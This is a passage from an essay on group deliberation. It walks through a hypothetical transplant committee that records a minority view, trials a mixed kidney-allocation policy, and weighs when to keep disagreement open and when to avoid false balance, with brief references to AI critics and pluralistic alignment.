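Next, Ana, Ben and Carla, who favor saving the most years, meet separately from Lena and Marco, who favor equal chances. Each side writes its case. The two sides then meet, and each must summarize the other's case until the other side accepts the summary. The members settle the factual questions they can, such as how long patients of different ages survive. They also discuss several pairs of imaginary patients, which shows whether they mean the same thing by "fair".

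Everyone then rates the choice again in private.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Lena | Marco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| After discussion | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The average is still 5.4 and the majority is still three to two, but Ben and Lena have moved toward each other. The committee decides that four out of five kidneys will go to the patients expected to gain the most years, and the fifth will go by lottery. This keeps the losing option in use, so the committee can learn from it. The policy ends after a year unless the members vote to renew it, so that it doesn't continue simply because nobody objected.

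Lena and Marco write the minority statement themselves. They argue that every patient is owed an equal chance, even if this saves fewer years, and they predict that older patients will stop joining the waiting list. The committee can check the prediction but not the claim about what patients are owed, so at the review all members read both statements and answer privately again. At least one member should be new to the committee.

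No study seems to have tested this whole sequence, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from studies of factual questions. The sequence would take several meetings, which makes sense for a policy that affects hundreds of patients but not for a decision due tonight. A short trial would limit the harm to patients if the policy is a mistake.

### When disagreement is not worth keeping

Objections take time and can wear people out. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) hypothesizes that moderate challenge from an AI critic improves decisions and satisfaction, while too much overloads the group and makes members less willing to use the critic again. One junior in the study made a similar point, saying that if the outcome will be the same either way, the group might as well save its energy.

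A committee should also reject some views. If a member says that transplants never help patients over 60, the committee can use the records to refute the claim, and it need not reopen the question every year. And it can refuse to consider allocating kidneys by race, even if nobody can prove that policy wrong the way they could a factual claim.

Presenting a weak view as the equal of a strong one creates false balance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable only if it has some inconclusive evidence behind it or a large part of the population agrees with it. A defense of slavery would once have passed the second test, and an early argument against slavery might have failed it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that any list of acceptable views depends on who proposed them and who judged them. Counting supporters or asking a panel of experts would only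 change who makes this judgment.

A group can limit the damage from a wrong judgment by setting different rules for what it records, what it discusses and how it decides. Keeping a rejected argument on file, along with the reasons for rejecting it, takes little effort. Discussion time is scarcer, so the group can require a new fact, or an affected person it has not yet heard, before it reopens the question. It can keep the record and rehear the argument without giving the argument's supporters a veto over the decision.
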